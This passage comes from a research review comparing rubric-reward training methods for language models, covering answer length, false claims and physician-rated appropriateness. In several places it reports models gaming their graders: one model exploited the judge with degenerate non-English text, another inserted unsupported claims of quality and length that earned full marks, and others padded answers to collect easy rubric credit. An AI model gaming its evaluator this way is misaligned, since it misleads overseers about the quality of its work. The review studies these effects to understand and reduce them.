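GRPO added about 10 true claims and 12.5 false ones per answer, so about 55% of the added claims were false. For self-distillation, a little over 40% were false. These figures are approximate because they come from changes in the averages. If training also replaced some of the original claims, the error rate among newly written claims could be different.

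Compared with a self-distilled answer, the average GRPO answer contained about four more true claims and eight more false ones. Yet the GRPO model had the higher HealthBench score in the earlier table, 32.9 to 30.1. A developer who looked only at the rubric score would have chosen the model that made nearly twice as many false claims. (The audit used the last checkpoint and the score came from an earlier one, but at every audited checkpoint after training began, GRPO had more false claims and a higher share of them.)

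The rise in the share of false claims conflicts with the earlier Scale AI audit, where the error rate did not track rubric satisfaction. The training judge may be part of the reason. Rezaei and colleagues argue that because GPT-4o-mini graded leniently, the model learned that making more claims earned more reward than choosing true ones. They audited only the GRPO model trained with this judge, so their results don't show whether using GPT-OSS-120B as the judge would have prevented the rise.

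Greater length alone may explain part of the rise in the error rate under GRPO. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) asked for biographies of different lengths and found that the share of correct facts fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at around 500. The false share thus rose by 4 points, to 1.7 times its starting level. Under GRPO it rose by almost 15 points, but only to 1.5 times its starting level. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison.

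The absolute error rates also depend on a strict definition of error. GPT-5.4 had to count a claim as incorrect if it was oversimplified, outdated or missing a critical caveat, so some "false" claims may be acceptable statements in plain language. This rule would penalize a long list of brief points most. Two audits of the untrained model's answers gave nearly the same counts (4.8 and 4.9 false claims), which shows that the procedure is consistent, but not that its verdicts are right, and no physician checked them. The paper treats the audit as supporting evidence, and the results are best read as a comparison between two models under one strict grader.

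### Models that write out their reasoning

The difference in length largely disappeared on Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-8B-Thinking, which write out long reasoning before they answer. In medicine, both training methods lengthened the output by a few hundred tokens, a small relative change because the outputs were already long. In science, GRPO made the output shorter than the untrained model's, while self-distillation made it slightly longer. Self-distillation scored higher on seven of the eight tests with these models, which is why its average gains over all four models are slightly larger, at 6.1 points against GRPO's 5.9 in medicine and 4.9 against 4.5 in science.

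These token counts include the reasoning, which made up roughly 70% of the generated text in the medical runs. The total can therefore fall while the answer grows. For example, if a model cuts its reasoning from 700 tokens to 500 and lengthens its answer from 300 to 450, its total output falls by 5% but the answer becomes 50% longer. Without separate counts, the Qwen3 results can't show whether GRPO's answers became more concise.

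The two methods also treated the reasoning differently. The teacher was given the rubric and often went through its items by number in its reasoning, despite instructions not to mention it. An automatic search found references to the rubric in 70% of the 4B model's reasoning on medical prompts and 73% of the 8B model's. Rezaei and colleagues therefore excluded reasoning tokens from the self-distillation loss. GRPO applies one advantage to the whole output, so it can directly shorten or lengthen the reasoning. This may explain some of the difference between the model families.

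### Distillation in other laboratories

Later comparisons of rubric-based distillation with GRPO by other groups don't support a general rule that distillation gives shorter answers. Bablani, Gupta and Chen tested both methods at Apple on Qwen2.5-7B in *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026). The average length of HealthBench answers ranged only from 1,157 to 1,700 characters across all their methods, and adjusting the scores for length didn't change the ranking. Self-distillation with rubrics scored between 0.203 and 0.215, compared with 0.193 for GRPO.

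Apple's GRPO run was much more restrained than Scale AI's. It lasted 200 steps instead of 490, the chosen checkpoint came from step 50, and the KL penalty coefficient was ten times as large. Bablani and colleagues needed this penalty because, in a run without it, the model learned to exploit the judge with degenerate non-English text. GRPO answers may have stayed short because the model had changed so little, which would also explain its small gain over the untrained model's 0.169.

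Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba found in *RELAY* that adding self-distillation to GRPO made answers longer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on medical prompts with its reasoning mode switched off. GRPO alone produced answers averaging 1,023 tokens. Adding self-distillation on every sampled answer raised the average to 2,262 tokens, while distilling only on answers with above-average rewards raised it to 1,309. The researchers suggest that when a student's answer contains a mistake, the teacher's predictions show how to continue or repair it, so the student learns to elaborate on poor answers.

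The longest answers did not score highest in this experiment. Distilling every answer improved the validation score by 6.8 points, compared with 5.6 for GRPO alone. A more selective version gained 7.9 points with answers of 1,482 tokens. The paper gives lengths only for GRPO with and without distillation, so it doesn't contradict the Scale AI finding about self-distillation alone. But self-distillation alone scored 2 to 5 points lower than GRPO on all four tests drawn from the training datasets, which weakens the claim that the two methods score alike.

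*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found mixed results when a larger model was the teacher. For Qwen2.5-7B, distillation and direct Rubric-RL scored almost the same on HealthBench (0.582 and 0.583). Rubric-RL scored higher on ResearchQA (0.672 to 0.614), while distillation scored higher on RubricHub's science questions (0.705 to 0.651). The similar scores at Scale AI may therefore not hold for other models, judges or tests.

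Wang and colleagues also compared distillation with imitation as preparation for Rubric-RL. For imitation, they trained the student on complete answers that the teacher had written with the rubric in view. After imitation, Rubric-RL produced the kind of self-praise that He and colleagues had seen in instruction following. One science answer contained claims that it was "at least 7000 words long" and met the rubric, but it left out the derivation the user had asked for. The training judge gave it full marks. A keyword search flagged 75.2% of this model's answers for such language, compared with 1.7% for the model prepared by distillation. When the judge regraded the flagged answers under instructions to ignore unsupported claims of quality, the imitation-trained model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the distilled model's fell from 0.894 to 0.889.

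## Clinical consultation: shorter answers and regrouped criteria

Self-distillation removes the rubric reward, so it can't show which part of that reward makes answers worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, keeps the reward and changes the step that combines the verdicts on separate criteria into one number. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical prompts and rubrics from RubricHub. Under ordinary additive aggregation, the average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700, or from roughly 500 words to almost 2,000.

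The study measures coverage and appropriateness with physician-written criteria from HealthBench, which the researchers kept out of training. Coverage is the score on the benchmark's full rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on 34 criteria that physicians agreed on, about matters such as when to send someone to emergency care and when to ask for missing information. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's scores are averages over three runs, all of which scored below 29 on appropriateness. In a version with 8 billion parameters, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

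When the researchers repeated the training and scored a checkpoint every 50 steps, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by step 300. Because most of the drop came so early, ending training sooner would have avoided only part of it.

Answers grew 3.9 times, about as much as in the medical run by Ryu and colleagues. They nearly tripled in a medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues. All three groups used RubricHub's long medical rubrics, so much of the growth may come from that one collection. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), another report on a medical model, describes the same tendency to "cover everything". But medical rubric training doesn't always lengthen answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), the untrained model's answers averaged 683 tokens, probably close to Qwen3-4B's starting length. They shrank to 425 tokens after training on human-written rubrics and to 364 with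 the paper's own rubric reward.

### A short message and a very long answer

One user in the test set writes only "My baby has a fever." Two physician criteria apply. The first requires a referral to emergency care that is urgent enough without being alarmist and isn't "overly verbose, unclear, or indirect". The second requires the model either to find out the facts that determine whether the baby needs emergency care or to give advice for each likely case. The user doesn't give the baby's age, for example, which matters because a fever is much more worrying in a newborn than in an older child.

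The model trained with the additive reward gave an answer of 10,890 characters, about 1,800 words. The study's main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded it as meeting neither criterion. A model trained with ProRubric, the study's alternative reward, gave an answer of 5,277 characters that met both.

The first criterion describes answer dilution, where a parent who has to search through 1,800 words for the instruction to seek care may miss it. The second failure is an omission. In the judge's view, the answer didn't ask for the missing facts or sort its advice by case, despite its length. The researchers picked this example because it is unusually clear, and even the better answer is long for a frightened parent. The example also shows that the appropriateness score depends partly on length, since criteria like the first penalize wordiness directly.

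### Why a sum pays for the easiest additions

Under additive aggregation, meeting criterion $j$ raises the reward by

$$\Delta R_j = \frac{w_j}{\sum_i w_i}$$

whatever else the answer contains. The payment depends only on the criterion's weight. It doesn't depend on how hard the criterion is to meet, or on whether the answer gets the main decision right. On a rubric with 30 equally weighted criteria, working out that a patient needs an ambulance earns 3.3 points out of 100, and so does naming a common side effect.

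GRPO probably makes this worse. Some of the eight answers sampled per prompt will happen to include a sentence naming a side effect far more often than any will reach a correct decision that the model usually misses. Training therefore has many more opportunities to reinforce the sentence.

Mahmoud and colleagues favor a different explanation, in which rubrics fail to penalize important faults. If the fixed-rate argument is right, even a rubric that lists everything important can reward the wrong answer.

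The researchers tested the argument before training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 training prompts in several fixed ways and recorded how each edit changed the reward. The table gives the average changes in points out of 100 for the additive reward and three alternatives described below.

| Edit to the answer | Additive | Verbatim groups | One holistic score | ProRubric |
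|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Satisfy a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +3.3 |
| Add a needless medical test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Drop the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Under the additive reward, naming an item added 7.3 points, while dropping the key advice lowered the reward by only 0.9. That is less than the 1.1 points by which the reward moved when an answer was reworded without changing its content.

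The alternatives give much less credit for empty mentions, and two of them clearly penalize needless tests. However, none penalizes missing advice heavily, and even ProRubric deducts only 2.2 points. If these rewards produce better answers, it is probably because they give less credit for easy additions, not because they detect a missed decision.

Adding correct, relevant material that no criterion required earned 22.7 points under the additive reward, about three times as much as merely naming an item. Since the reward counts only criteria, the judge must have credited this material toward items on the list, either because it overlapped with them or because the judge graded leniently. On 35 medical answers with larger additions, the added material earned 41.4 points under the additive reward and 48.8 under ProRubric. ProRubric therefore still strongly rewards a model for writing more, as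 long as the extra text has some substance.

### Criteria that must hold together

ProRubric sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups, called protocol-level dimensions, before training starts. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, does the sorting and rewrites each group as a paragraph describing what a good answer achieves. The paragraph also contains a failure clause, which lists conditions that make the answer fail the whole dimension. The reward is

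$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k z_k}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad z_k = (1-f_k)\prod_{j \in G_k} s_j, \qquad W_k = \sum_{j \in G_k} |w_j|$$

Here $G_k$ is the set of criteria in dimension $k$, and the dimension's weight $W_k$ is the sum of their absolute weights. The score $s_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$, and $f_k$ is 1 if the failure clause applies; each is 0 otherwise. Because the scores in a dimension are multiplied, an answer must meet every criterion to earn the full weight, and meeting four out of five earns nothing. The formula describes the intended logic, but the training judge reads the paragraph and gives one yes or no for the whole dimension, without scoring each criterion.

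In one training prompt, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. ProRubric turns them into four dimensions:

- Emergency recognition (weight 59) requires advice to get urgent in-person care.
- Probabilistic differential (118) requires a range of possible causes, from muscle strain to internal injury.
- Expected workup (36) requires a description of the examination, laboratory tests and scans.
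- Accessible communication (20) requires clear organization and explanations of medical terms.

An answer that fails emergency recognition but satisfies the other three dimensions still scores 174/233, or 0.75. One that satisfies only emergency recognition scores 0.25. The researchers acknowledge that success on one dimension can still make up for failure on another, although criteria within the same dimension can no longer offset each other.

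The failure clauses don't necessarily discourage long answers. About six of the ten failure conditions in this example are omissions, such as leaving out a CT scan of both regions or ending without a summary of the safety message, and the model has to write more to avoid them. The clauses can stop a model from collecting easy points within a dimension, but a patient deciding whether to go to hospital still gets a long description of laboratory tests.

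### What changed when the aggregation changed

The researchers compared ProRubric with control rewards that isolate parts of it. One uses the same groups but keeps the original wording of every criterion, and tells the judge that all criteria in a group must hold. Another, the implicit method of Gunjal and colleagues, gives a single grade for the whole unmodified checklist. The remaining controls keep the additive sum and change something else. All scores below come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and results for the trained models are averages over three runs.

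| Training reward | Average length (characters) | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 3,000 | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Additive | 11,700 | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Additive, half the output limit | 6,800 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Additive, reweighted criteria | 12,400 | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Additive, plus an appropriateness criterion | 10,600 | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Verbatim groups | 10,400 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
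| One holistic score | 10,700 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 9,800 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric, partial credit | 11,500 | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric, one dimension | 9,600 | 33.5 | 36.9 |
| ProRubric, no failure clauses | 10,600 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric, plus an appropriateness criterion | 9,200 | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them raised appropriateness by 8.9 points, recovering about a third of what was lost in additive training. ProRubric raised it by 10.8 points. Both methods also slightly increased coverage, so the improvement didn't come from ignoring the checklist. This is good evidence that adding up the criterion scores causes some of the loss in appropriateness.

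The ProRubric results are weaker evidence for the idea that criteria must hold jointly. A single holistic score, which used no groups, did as well as ProRubric, and so did a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each dimension. As the researchers conclude, no criterion earns credit alone under any of these rewards. The failure clauses may not matter much either. Removing them lowered the score by 2.3 points, but ProRubric's three runs had a standard deviation of 2.7, and the removal was incomplete because it relied on matching particular phrases.

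The researchers also merged all the criteria into one dimension, which gave the same appropriateness but slightly lower coverage. In about two-thirds of the groups GRPO sampled, all eight answers received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from those groups.

Even the best of these aggregation rules left appropriateness about 17 points below the untrained model's. The results don't rule out the medical criteria as a cause, although the paper's abstract says they "are not to blame". Most of the loss remained after regrouping, so missing penalties, a lenient judge and rubrics that require too much could all have contributed.

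### Controls that kept the sum

Reweighting the criteria made no difference, even though the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, set formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and subtracted points for needless tests. Critical criteria made up 13.5% of the total. If all criteria had started with equal weights, these changes would have given the critical ones about 38% of the positive weight, so the model could still have earned most of the reward from other criteria. Ryu and colleagues also found that changing weights did little to shorten medical answers.

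Adding a single criterion, that the answer address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, worked much better. It raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 under the additive reward, nearly as much as verbatim grouping did. The researchers gave it the weight of an average ProRubric dimension, so on a rubric with four dimensions it makes up a fifth of the new total, far more than a typical criterion. The two general criteria that Ryu and colleagues added to rubrics of about thirty items had much less influence.

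This result complicates the paper's claim that only changes in aggregation help, because the criteria were still summed. The researchers discount it because the new criterion nearly duplicates what the appropriateness test measures. That overlap is a fair reason to treat 34.2 as a generous estimate. But the result is also consistent with the explanation that the rubrics lacked penalties, since the original rubrics had no comparable criterion requiring focus. Combining the new criterion with ProRubric brought appropriateness to 43.1, so the two changes seem to fix partly different problems.

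The new criterion was also a crude measure of focus, though it still helped. The training judge marked it unmet on 54.0% of the untrained model's answers. Adding rubric terms to those answers raised the share to 81.7%, while deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1%, so the criterion was evidently much more sensitive to extra material than to missing advice. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the unmet verdicts and judged 52.0% of those on the original answers unwarranted.

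Supervised fine-tuning on answers from the same collection gave the highest appropriateness score, 66.3, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model. Its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. The ProRubric study takes this as a sign that the data does harm only when used as an additive reward. However, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write six answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest rubric score, provided it passed a threshold. The fine-tuned model therefore learned to imitate a much stronger model, which could raise appropriateness regardless of the rubrics. The result does show that choosing the best of six good answers by rubric score doesn't ruin them. Reinforcement learning optimizes for the score much more strongly, because the model keeps producing new answers to raise it.

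The study also tested self-distillation, following the method of Rezaei and colleagues. Answers averaged 4,700 characters and scored 41.7 on appropriateness, but coverage fell to 25.6, slightly below the untrained model. By contrast, in Scale AI's experiments on models of similar size, self-distillation had raised coverage about as much as GRPO.

### Other tests of aggregation

Two other groups compared aggregation rules while holding the criteria fixed. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, trained models with a reward called GEAR, which discounts a criterion if the answer probably fails a more basic one. With one prerequisite, the discounted score is

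$$\hat{q} = p\,\big(q_0 + (1-q_0)\lambda\big)$$

Here $p$ is the judge's score for the criterion, $q_0$ is the score for its prerequisite, and $\lambda$ is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for listing warning signs but only 0.1 for recommending emergency care. If recommending emergency care is a strong prerequisite for the warning-signs criterion, with $\lambda = 0.2$, the credit for the warning signs drops from 0.9 to about 0.25.

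Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.7 on 500 HealthBench conversations after training with a plain sum and 62.9 with GEAR. A stricter version, which cancelled credit completely when a prerequisite failed, scored 54.6. Lv and colleagues suggest that strict gating discards valid partial credit when the judge makes mistakes. ProRubric's all-or-nothing dimensions did not have this problem, perhaps because its judge was better or because it gave one verdict per dimension. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a strict gate for questions about images, counting minor criteria only if the essential ones are met.

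In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's answer to the one from the plain sum in 72.9% of non-tied pairs. They judged how well the answers seemed to fit the rubric, not whether the medical content was correct. Lv and colleagues don't report answer lengths in their main results, so the preference could partly reflect GEAR's answers being longer or shorter.

The choice of formula seems to matter much less for grading existing answers than for training. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and varied only how they combined the scores. Accuracy at picking the better of two answers stayed between 71.3% and 73.3% across four schemes and two judges. The schemes changed the weights and the levels at which scores combined, so they didn't test ProRubric's rule directly. This finding is compatible with the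 training results. A model that has never trained on a rubric hasn't been rewarded for collecting easy points while missing the hard ones, so the sum can rank its answers reasonably well. The sum's weakness starts to matter once training rewards that behavior.

### Is length "the vehicle, not the cause"?

The ProRubric study calls length "the vehicle, not the cause" of the loss. Its first evidence is the run with half the output limit, which it calls length-matched. That run's answers were 42% shorter than those from ordinary additive training, but appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1, well within the variation between runs. They were also 3,000 characters shorter than ProRubric's and scored almost ten points lower. Length therefore can't explain why ProRubric did better than the additive reward.

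The name "length-matched" is misleading, though, because at 6,800 characters the answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. If appropriateness fell steadily with length, from 54.1 at 3,000 characters to 26.0 at 11,700, these answers should have scored about 42. They scored 27.1, which rules out such a steady decline. Most of the harm may still happen between 3,000 and 6,800 characters, when the important advice first gets lost, with further text making little difference.

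It is also unclear how the lower limit shortened the answers. The average additive answer was probably about 2,500 tokens long, already below the new limit of 4,096. The standard training setup penalized answers within 4,096 tokens of the limit. If that setting stayed the same after the researchers halved the limit, the penalty would have applied from the first token, and the control would have worked more like a general length penalty than a cap.

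A second test limited both trained models' answers to 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judging without a rubric, chose ProRubric's answer in 83% of the decided medical pairs. The limit capped the answers' length but didn't equalize it. Without the limit, the additive model's answers averaged about 2,500 tokens, so many were probably cut off. ProRubric's answers were already shorter, so fewer would have been cut off. The result supports ProRubric for users of a system with that limit, but it doesn't show whether its answers were preferred for better content or because fewer were incomplete.

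Appropriateness scores differed by about ten points even between runs with answers of nearly equal length. ProRubric with partial credit scored 36.3 with answers of 11,500 characters, while additive training scored 26.0 with answers of 11,700. Training with a single holistic score, which used the original checklist unchanged, scored 36.7 with answers of 10,700 characters. The gap therefore depends on what the model learned to write rather than on answer length.

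The runs with a KL penalty suggest the opposite. A larger coefficient $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. Each cell in the table gives average length in characters, coverage and appropriateness, in that order.

| $\beta$ | Additive | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,700 / 32.1 / 26.0 | 9,800 / 35.0 / 36.8 |
| 0.005 | 12,700 / 28.8 / 25.8 | 9,100 / 30.2 / 36.9 |
| 0.01 | 12,300 / 27.7 / 27.9 | 4,900 / 30.5 / 48.0 |
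| 0.04 | 4,100 / 28.4 / 49.3 | 3,300 / 28.4 / 53.6 |

With the largest penalty, answers stayed near their original length and kept most or all of their appropriateness under both rewards, but they gained only 1.8 points of coverage. The researchers conclude that the penalty protects appropriateness only by stopping the model from learning. That is a reasonable reading of the bottom row, and it means those runs can't isolate the effect of length, because the penalty also held back every other kind of change.

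The ProRubric run at $\beta = 0.01$ doesn't fit this reading as well. It gained 3.9 points of coverage, about 70% of what ordinary additive training gained, with answers of 4,900 characters. Appropriateness fell by 6.1 points instead of 28.1. A model can evidently learn a fair amount from a rubric without a large loss, provided its answers stay fairly short and the reward isn't a plain sum. At the same $\beta$, the additive run produced answers of 12,300 characters. It gained only 1.1 points of coverage for more than 9,000 added characters, so very little of that text can have been what the physicians' rubrics required.

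Before these runs, the researchers set targets for ProRubric to lead the additive reward by at least 10 points at $\beta = 0.005$ and at least 5 at $\beta = 0.04$. It met the first target with a lead of 11.1 points and missed the second with a lead of 4.3. The miss is unsurprising because neither model had changed much at $\beta = 0.04$.

Across both tables, every run with answers above 6,000 characters scored at least 11 points below the untrained model, whatever its reward, while every run with answers below 4,200 characters scored within 5 points of it. Length can't account for the differences between long-answer models, but it may account for much of the gap between all of them and the untrained model. None of the medical controls tests this directly by training on the additive reward without a KL penalty and with a length limit that keeps answers near 3,000 characters.

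### How well the judges match physicians

The appropriateness criteria came from physicians, but a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged whether the answers met them. As a check, it also graded 29,511 cases that physicians had already graded with the same 34 criteria. It scored 0.62 for agreement with the physicians on a balanced F1 scale, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average physician scored 0.65 against other physicians, and GPT-4.1 had scored 0.71. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worst on criteria about how complex a response should be, scoring 0.45 against the physicians' 0.57. This is a concern here because these criteria may be the most relevant to whether an answer says too much.

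Physicians often disagree about these criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found split verdicts in 22.5% of the same cases. The rate was 25.8% for emergency referrals and 30.0% for criteria about seeking context, the two issues in the fever example. Physicians did not disagree significantly more about longer answers. But they graded answers from earlier models, so neither study shows how well people or judges grade the very long answers that rubric training produces.

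Random grading errors would mostly make the models' scores more alike, so they are unlikely to have caused a 28-point drop, but a judge that consistently marked down long answers could have. Two other judges therefore scored the same models. GPT-5.6-luna gave lower scores overall, with 33.7 for the untrained model, 14.4 for the additive model and 20.3 for ProRubric. Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training judge, gave them 78.0, 69.8 and 75.9. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, but ProRubric recovers about three-quarters of the loss on Doubao-lite's scores and less than a third on GPT-5.6-luna's.

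Doubao-lite's milder verdict probably reflects what the model learned in training. On the untrained model's answers, Doubao-lite accepted and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 27.5% of all positive physician criteria. After additive training, that share was between 44% and 46%. As at Scale AI, the model had apparently become better at getting judges from the same family as its training judge to mark criteria as met. Some of the loss in appropriateness may therefore come from the training judge's leniency, which the additive reward made easy to exploit.

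Comparisons of whole answers without a rubric are less favorable to ProRubric. In 300 medical comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the additively trained one by 136 to 71, and GPT-5.6-luna did so by 229 to 16, with the rest undecided. The ProRubric model's answers were three times as long as the untrained model's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric model to the untrained one by 132 to 64, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one by 162 to 40. The study did not ask physicians to compare these two models' answers.

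## Science, dialogue and writing: when judges disagree about longer answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained separate Qwen3-4B models for science, dialogue and writing, using the same additive reward as in medicine. Two judge models then compared whole answers without seeing a rubric. Both overwhelmingly favored the trained model in writing and leaned toward it in dialogue, but they reached opposite verdicts in science.

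The study doesn't report answer lengths for additive training in these three fields, so the evidence about added text comes from scores, blind comparisons and experiments with edited answers.

### One score for four fields

Physician criteria can't grade a short story or a question about chemistry, so the researchers used four general criteria in every field. A good answer:

- deals with the main request before any supplementary material
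- adapts to the context the user has given
- includes only material that helps, without repetition
- separates well-supported claims from uncertain ones.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked answers to 200 prompts per field against these criteria. The appropriateness score is the average pass rate, from 0 to 100. The changes in this table are averages over three training runs.

| Field | Untrained model | Change with additive reward | Change with ProRubric |
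|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The medical model lost almost exactly as much on the physician criteria (28.1 points), but the two scales measure different things. The general criteria mostly measure whether an answer is focused, not whether it gets a medical decision right, and none of them rewards completeness. Adding a correct and useful section may not raise an answer's score on this scale, and the answer fails the third criterion if the judge thinks the section unnecessary. A lower score is good evidence that the answer lost focus, but it doesn't establish that the answer became worse overall.

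In the blind comparisons, judges could count completeness in an answer's favor. Their instructions were to consider, in order, whether an answer addresses the question, suits the person asking, is accurate and avoids unnecessary length. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. A pair counts as undecided if the judge called a tie or changed its verdict when the order changed. The counts below combine the three training runs.

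| Field | Judge | Preferred untrained model | Preferred trained model | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 262 | 35 |
| Science | GPT-5.6-luna | 151 | 15 | 134 |
| Dialogue | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45 | 138 | 117 |
| Dialogue | GPT-5.6-luna | 81 | 99 | 114 |
| Writing | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 292 | 8 |
| Writing | GPT-5.6-luna | 4 | 266 | 30 |

In dialogue, GPT-5.6-luna's preference for the trained model is so slight that it could disappear with other training runs. The trained model scored lower on appropriateness there, mostly because of the criterion on unnecessary material. The improvement did not require this loss of focus, since ProRubric almost entirely avoided it and still scored slightly higher than additive training on Arena-Hard, the dialogue benchmark (18.6 against 17.3, up from 12.9 before training).

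### Science answers became more complete and less focused

In science, the untrained model won an average of 1.2% of decided pairs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge and 90.3% with GPT-5.6-luna. But GPT-5.6-luna left nearly half the pairs undecided, so the 90.3% overstates its certainty. Across all pairs, it preferred the untrained model about half the time and rarely preferred the trained one.

Both judges compared answers to questions from ResearchQA, where additive training had raised coverage from 51.8 to 62.9. Some of this gain could come from a judge that rewards length. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found little sign of that in six judges grading short answers against rubrics. On the same question, longer answers usually scored higher, but one family of writing models wrote answers 2.3 times as long as another's and got almost the same average score (0.868 against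 0.875). The judges apparently gave credit for the criteria an answer covered. If that also holds for longer answers, most of the coverage gain on ResearchQA comes from added content.

The multiple-choice results also suggest that science training taught the model something useful. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 41.1% to an average of 44.7% across three runs. This is weak evidence at this model size, because the test has only 198 questions and one run scored 39.4%, below the untrained model. The 8-billion-parameter version improved more clearly, from 42.9% to 49.8%.

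DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always preferred the trained model's science answers, but just 0–1% of the answers it preferred passed its own check for unnecessary material, compared with 35–42% of the untrained model's answers. These results are compatible because the check is pass/fail and doesn't measure how much unnecessary text an answer contains. About six in ten of the untrained model's answers also failed, so the check didn't distinguish between the answers in those pairs. In most of the other pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose an answer that failed over one that passed.

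On these prompts, appropriateness fell by 12 to 13 points. The pass rate for including only useful material fell by 35 to 36 points, which accounts for about 9 points of the drop in appropriateness, because each criterion makes up a quarter of that score. The pass rate for adapting to the user's context fell by 14 to 18 points, while the rate for dealing with the main request rose by 1 point. When comparing whole answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro evidently gave more weight to the greater completeness than to these faults, but GPT-5.6-luna usually didn't.

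### Which judge to believe about science

Judge models differ in how much they favor long answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five older models pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. On a scale from −1 (always prefers the shorter answer) to +1 (always prefers the longer one), Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. When the shorter answer had been cut off, all five chose the complete one at least 88% of the time, so they disagreed mainly about padding. Soumik didn't test either judge from the ProRubric study, so it's unclear whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro generally prefers longer answers or had good reason to value the extra science content.

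The results of a separate science experiment by Ryu and colleagues are closer to GPT-5.6-luna's judgments. Ordinary rubric training raised ResearchQA coverage from 48.3 to 64.4, but GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answers to the originals in only 16.1% of comparisons. Training with their reward for both coverage and precision raised coverage to 58.9, and GPT-5.4 preferred those answers 67.1% of the time. This training therefore achieved about two-thirds of the coverage gain with answers that GPT-5.4 usually preferred to the originals. However, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-luna are both OpenAI models and may both favor short answers. GPT-5.4 was also given a different prompt, which warned against long lists with errors.

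Ryu and colleagues' precision figures suggest that only roughly a fifth of the text added to science answers was necessary and correct. On RubricHub's science questions, answers grew by two-thirds, while the share of sentence-sized units that were both necessary and correct fell from 41.8% to 33.5%. If the average unit stayed the same length, the necessary and correct material grew by about a third, and everything else nearly doubled. The same calculation gives 18% for their medical answers, so science answers may have worsened less mainly because they grew less. Both estimates could be too low, because GPT-5.4 was given the rubric when judging necessity and may have rejected helpful material that the rubric didn't mention.

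People who work in these fields do value coverage. *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) had 31 annotators with doctoral-level expertise review its rubrics, and they thought that 87% of the criteria deserved at least a sentence in an answer and that omitting one would usually make the answer worse. With about eight criteria per question, an answer could meet this standard in a few paragraphs. The benchmark normally asks for about 250 words to limit length bias, and expert answers to similar questions in another dataset averaged 289. Without the length instruction, one deep-research system wrote 1,431 words instead of 267, and its coverage rose from 76.2% to 85.3%. A specialist compiling a survey might want the extra coverage, but someone looking for a quick explanation probably wouldn't read five times as much to get it.

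No human compared the science answers from the trained and untrained models in the ProRubric study. Judge models also disagreed about research plans, but for machine-learning plans, experts' preferences showed which judges were closer to human opinion.

ProRubric's science results suggest that much of the lost focus was avoidable. Its coverage was 61.1, only 1.8 points below additive training, and its appropriateness fell a third as much. GPT-5.6-luna still preferred the untrained model to the ProRubric one, but by 77 to 52, compared with 151 to 15 against the additive model, and it left 171 pairs undecided. The remaining gap in coverage could be chance, though the researchers also found that ProRubric sometimes left out niche methods that the additive model listed, which matters to readers who want every method in a literature.

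Regrouping the criteria without rewriting them helped much less in science than in medicine. In one run it recovered 2.6 points of appropriateness, and other methods that kept the criteria separate or only changed how the judge combined them recovered at most 3.2. ProRubric recovered 7.5 on average, so both its rewritten descriptions and its grouping seem to matter in science.

### Earning reward by naming or by explaining

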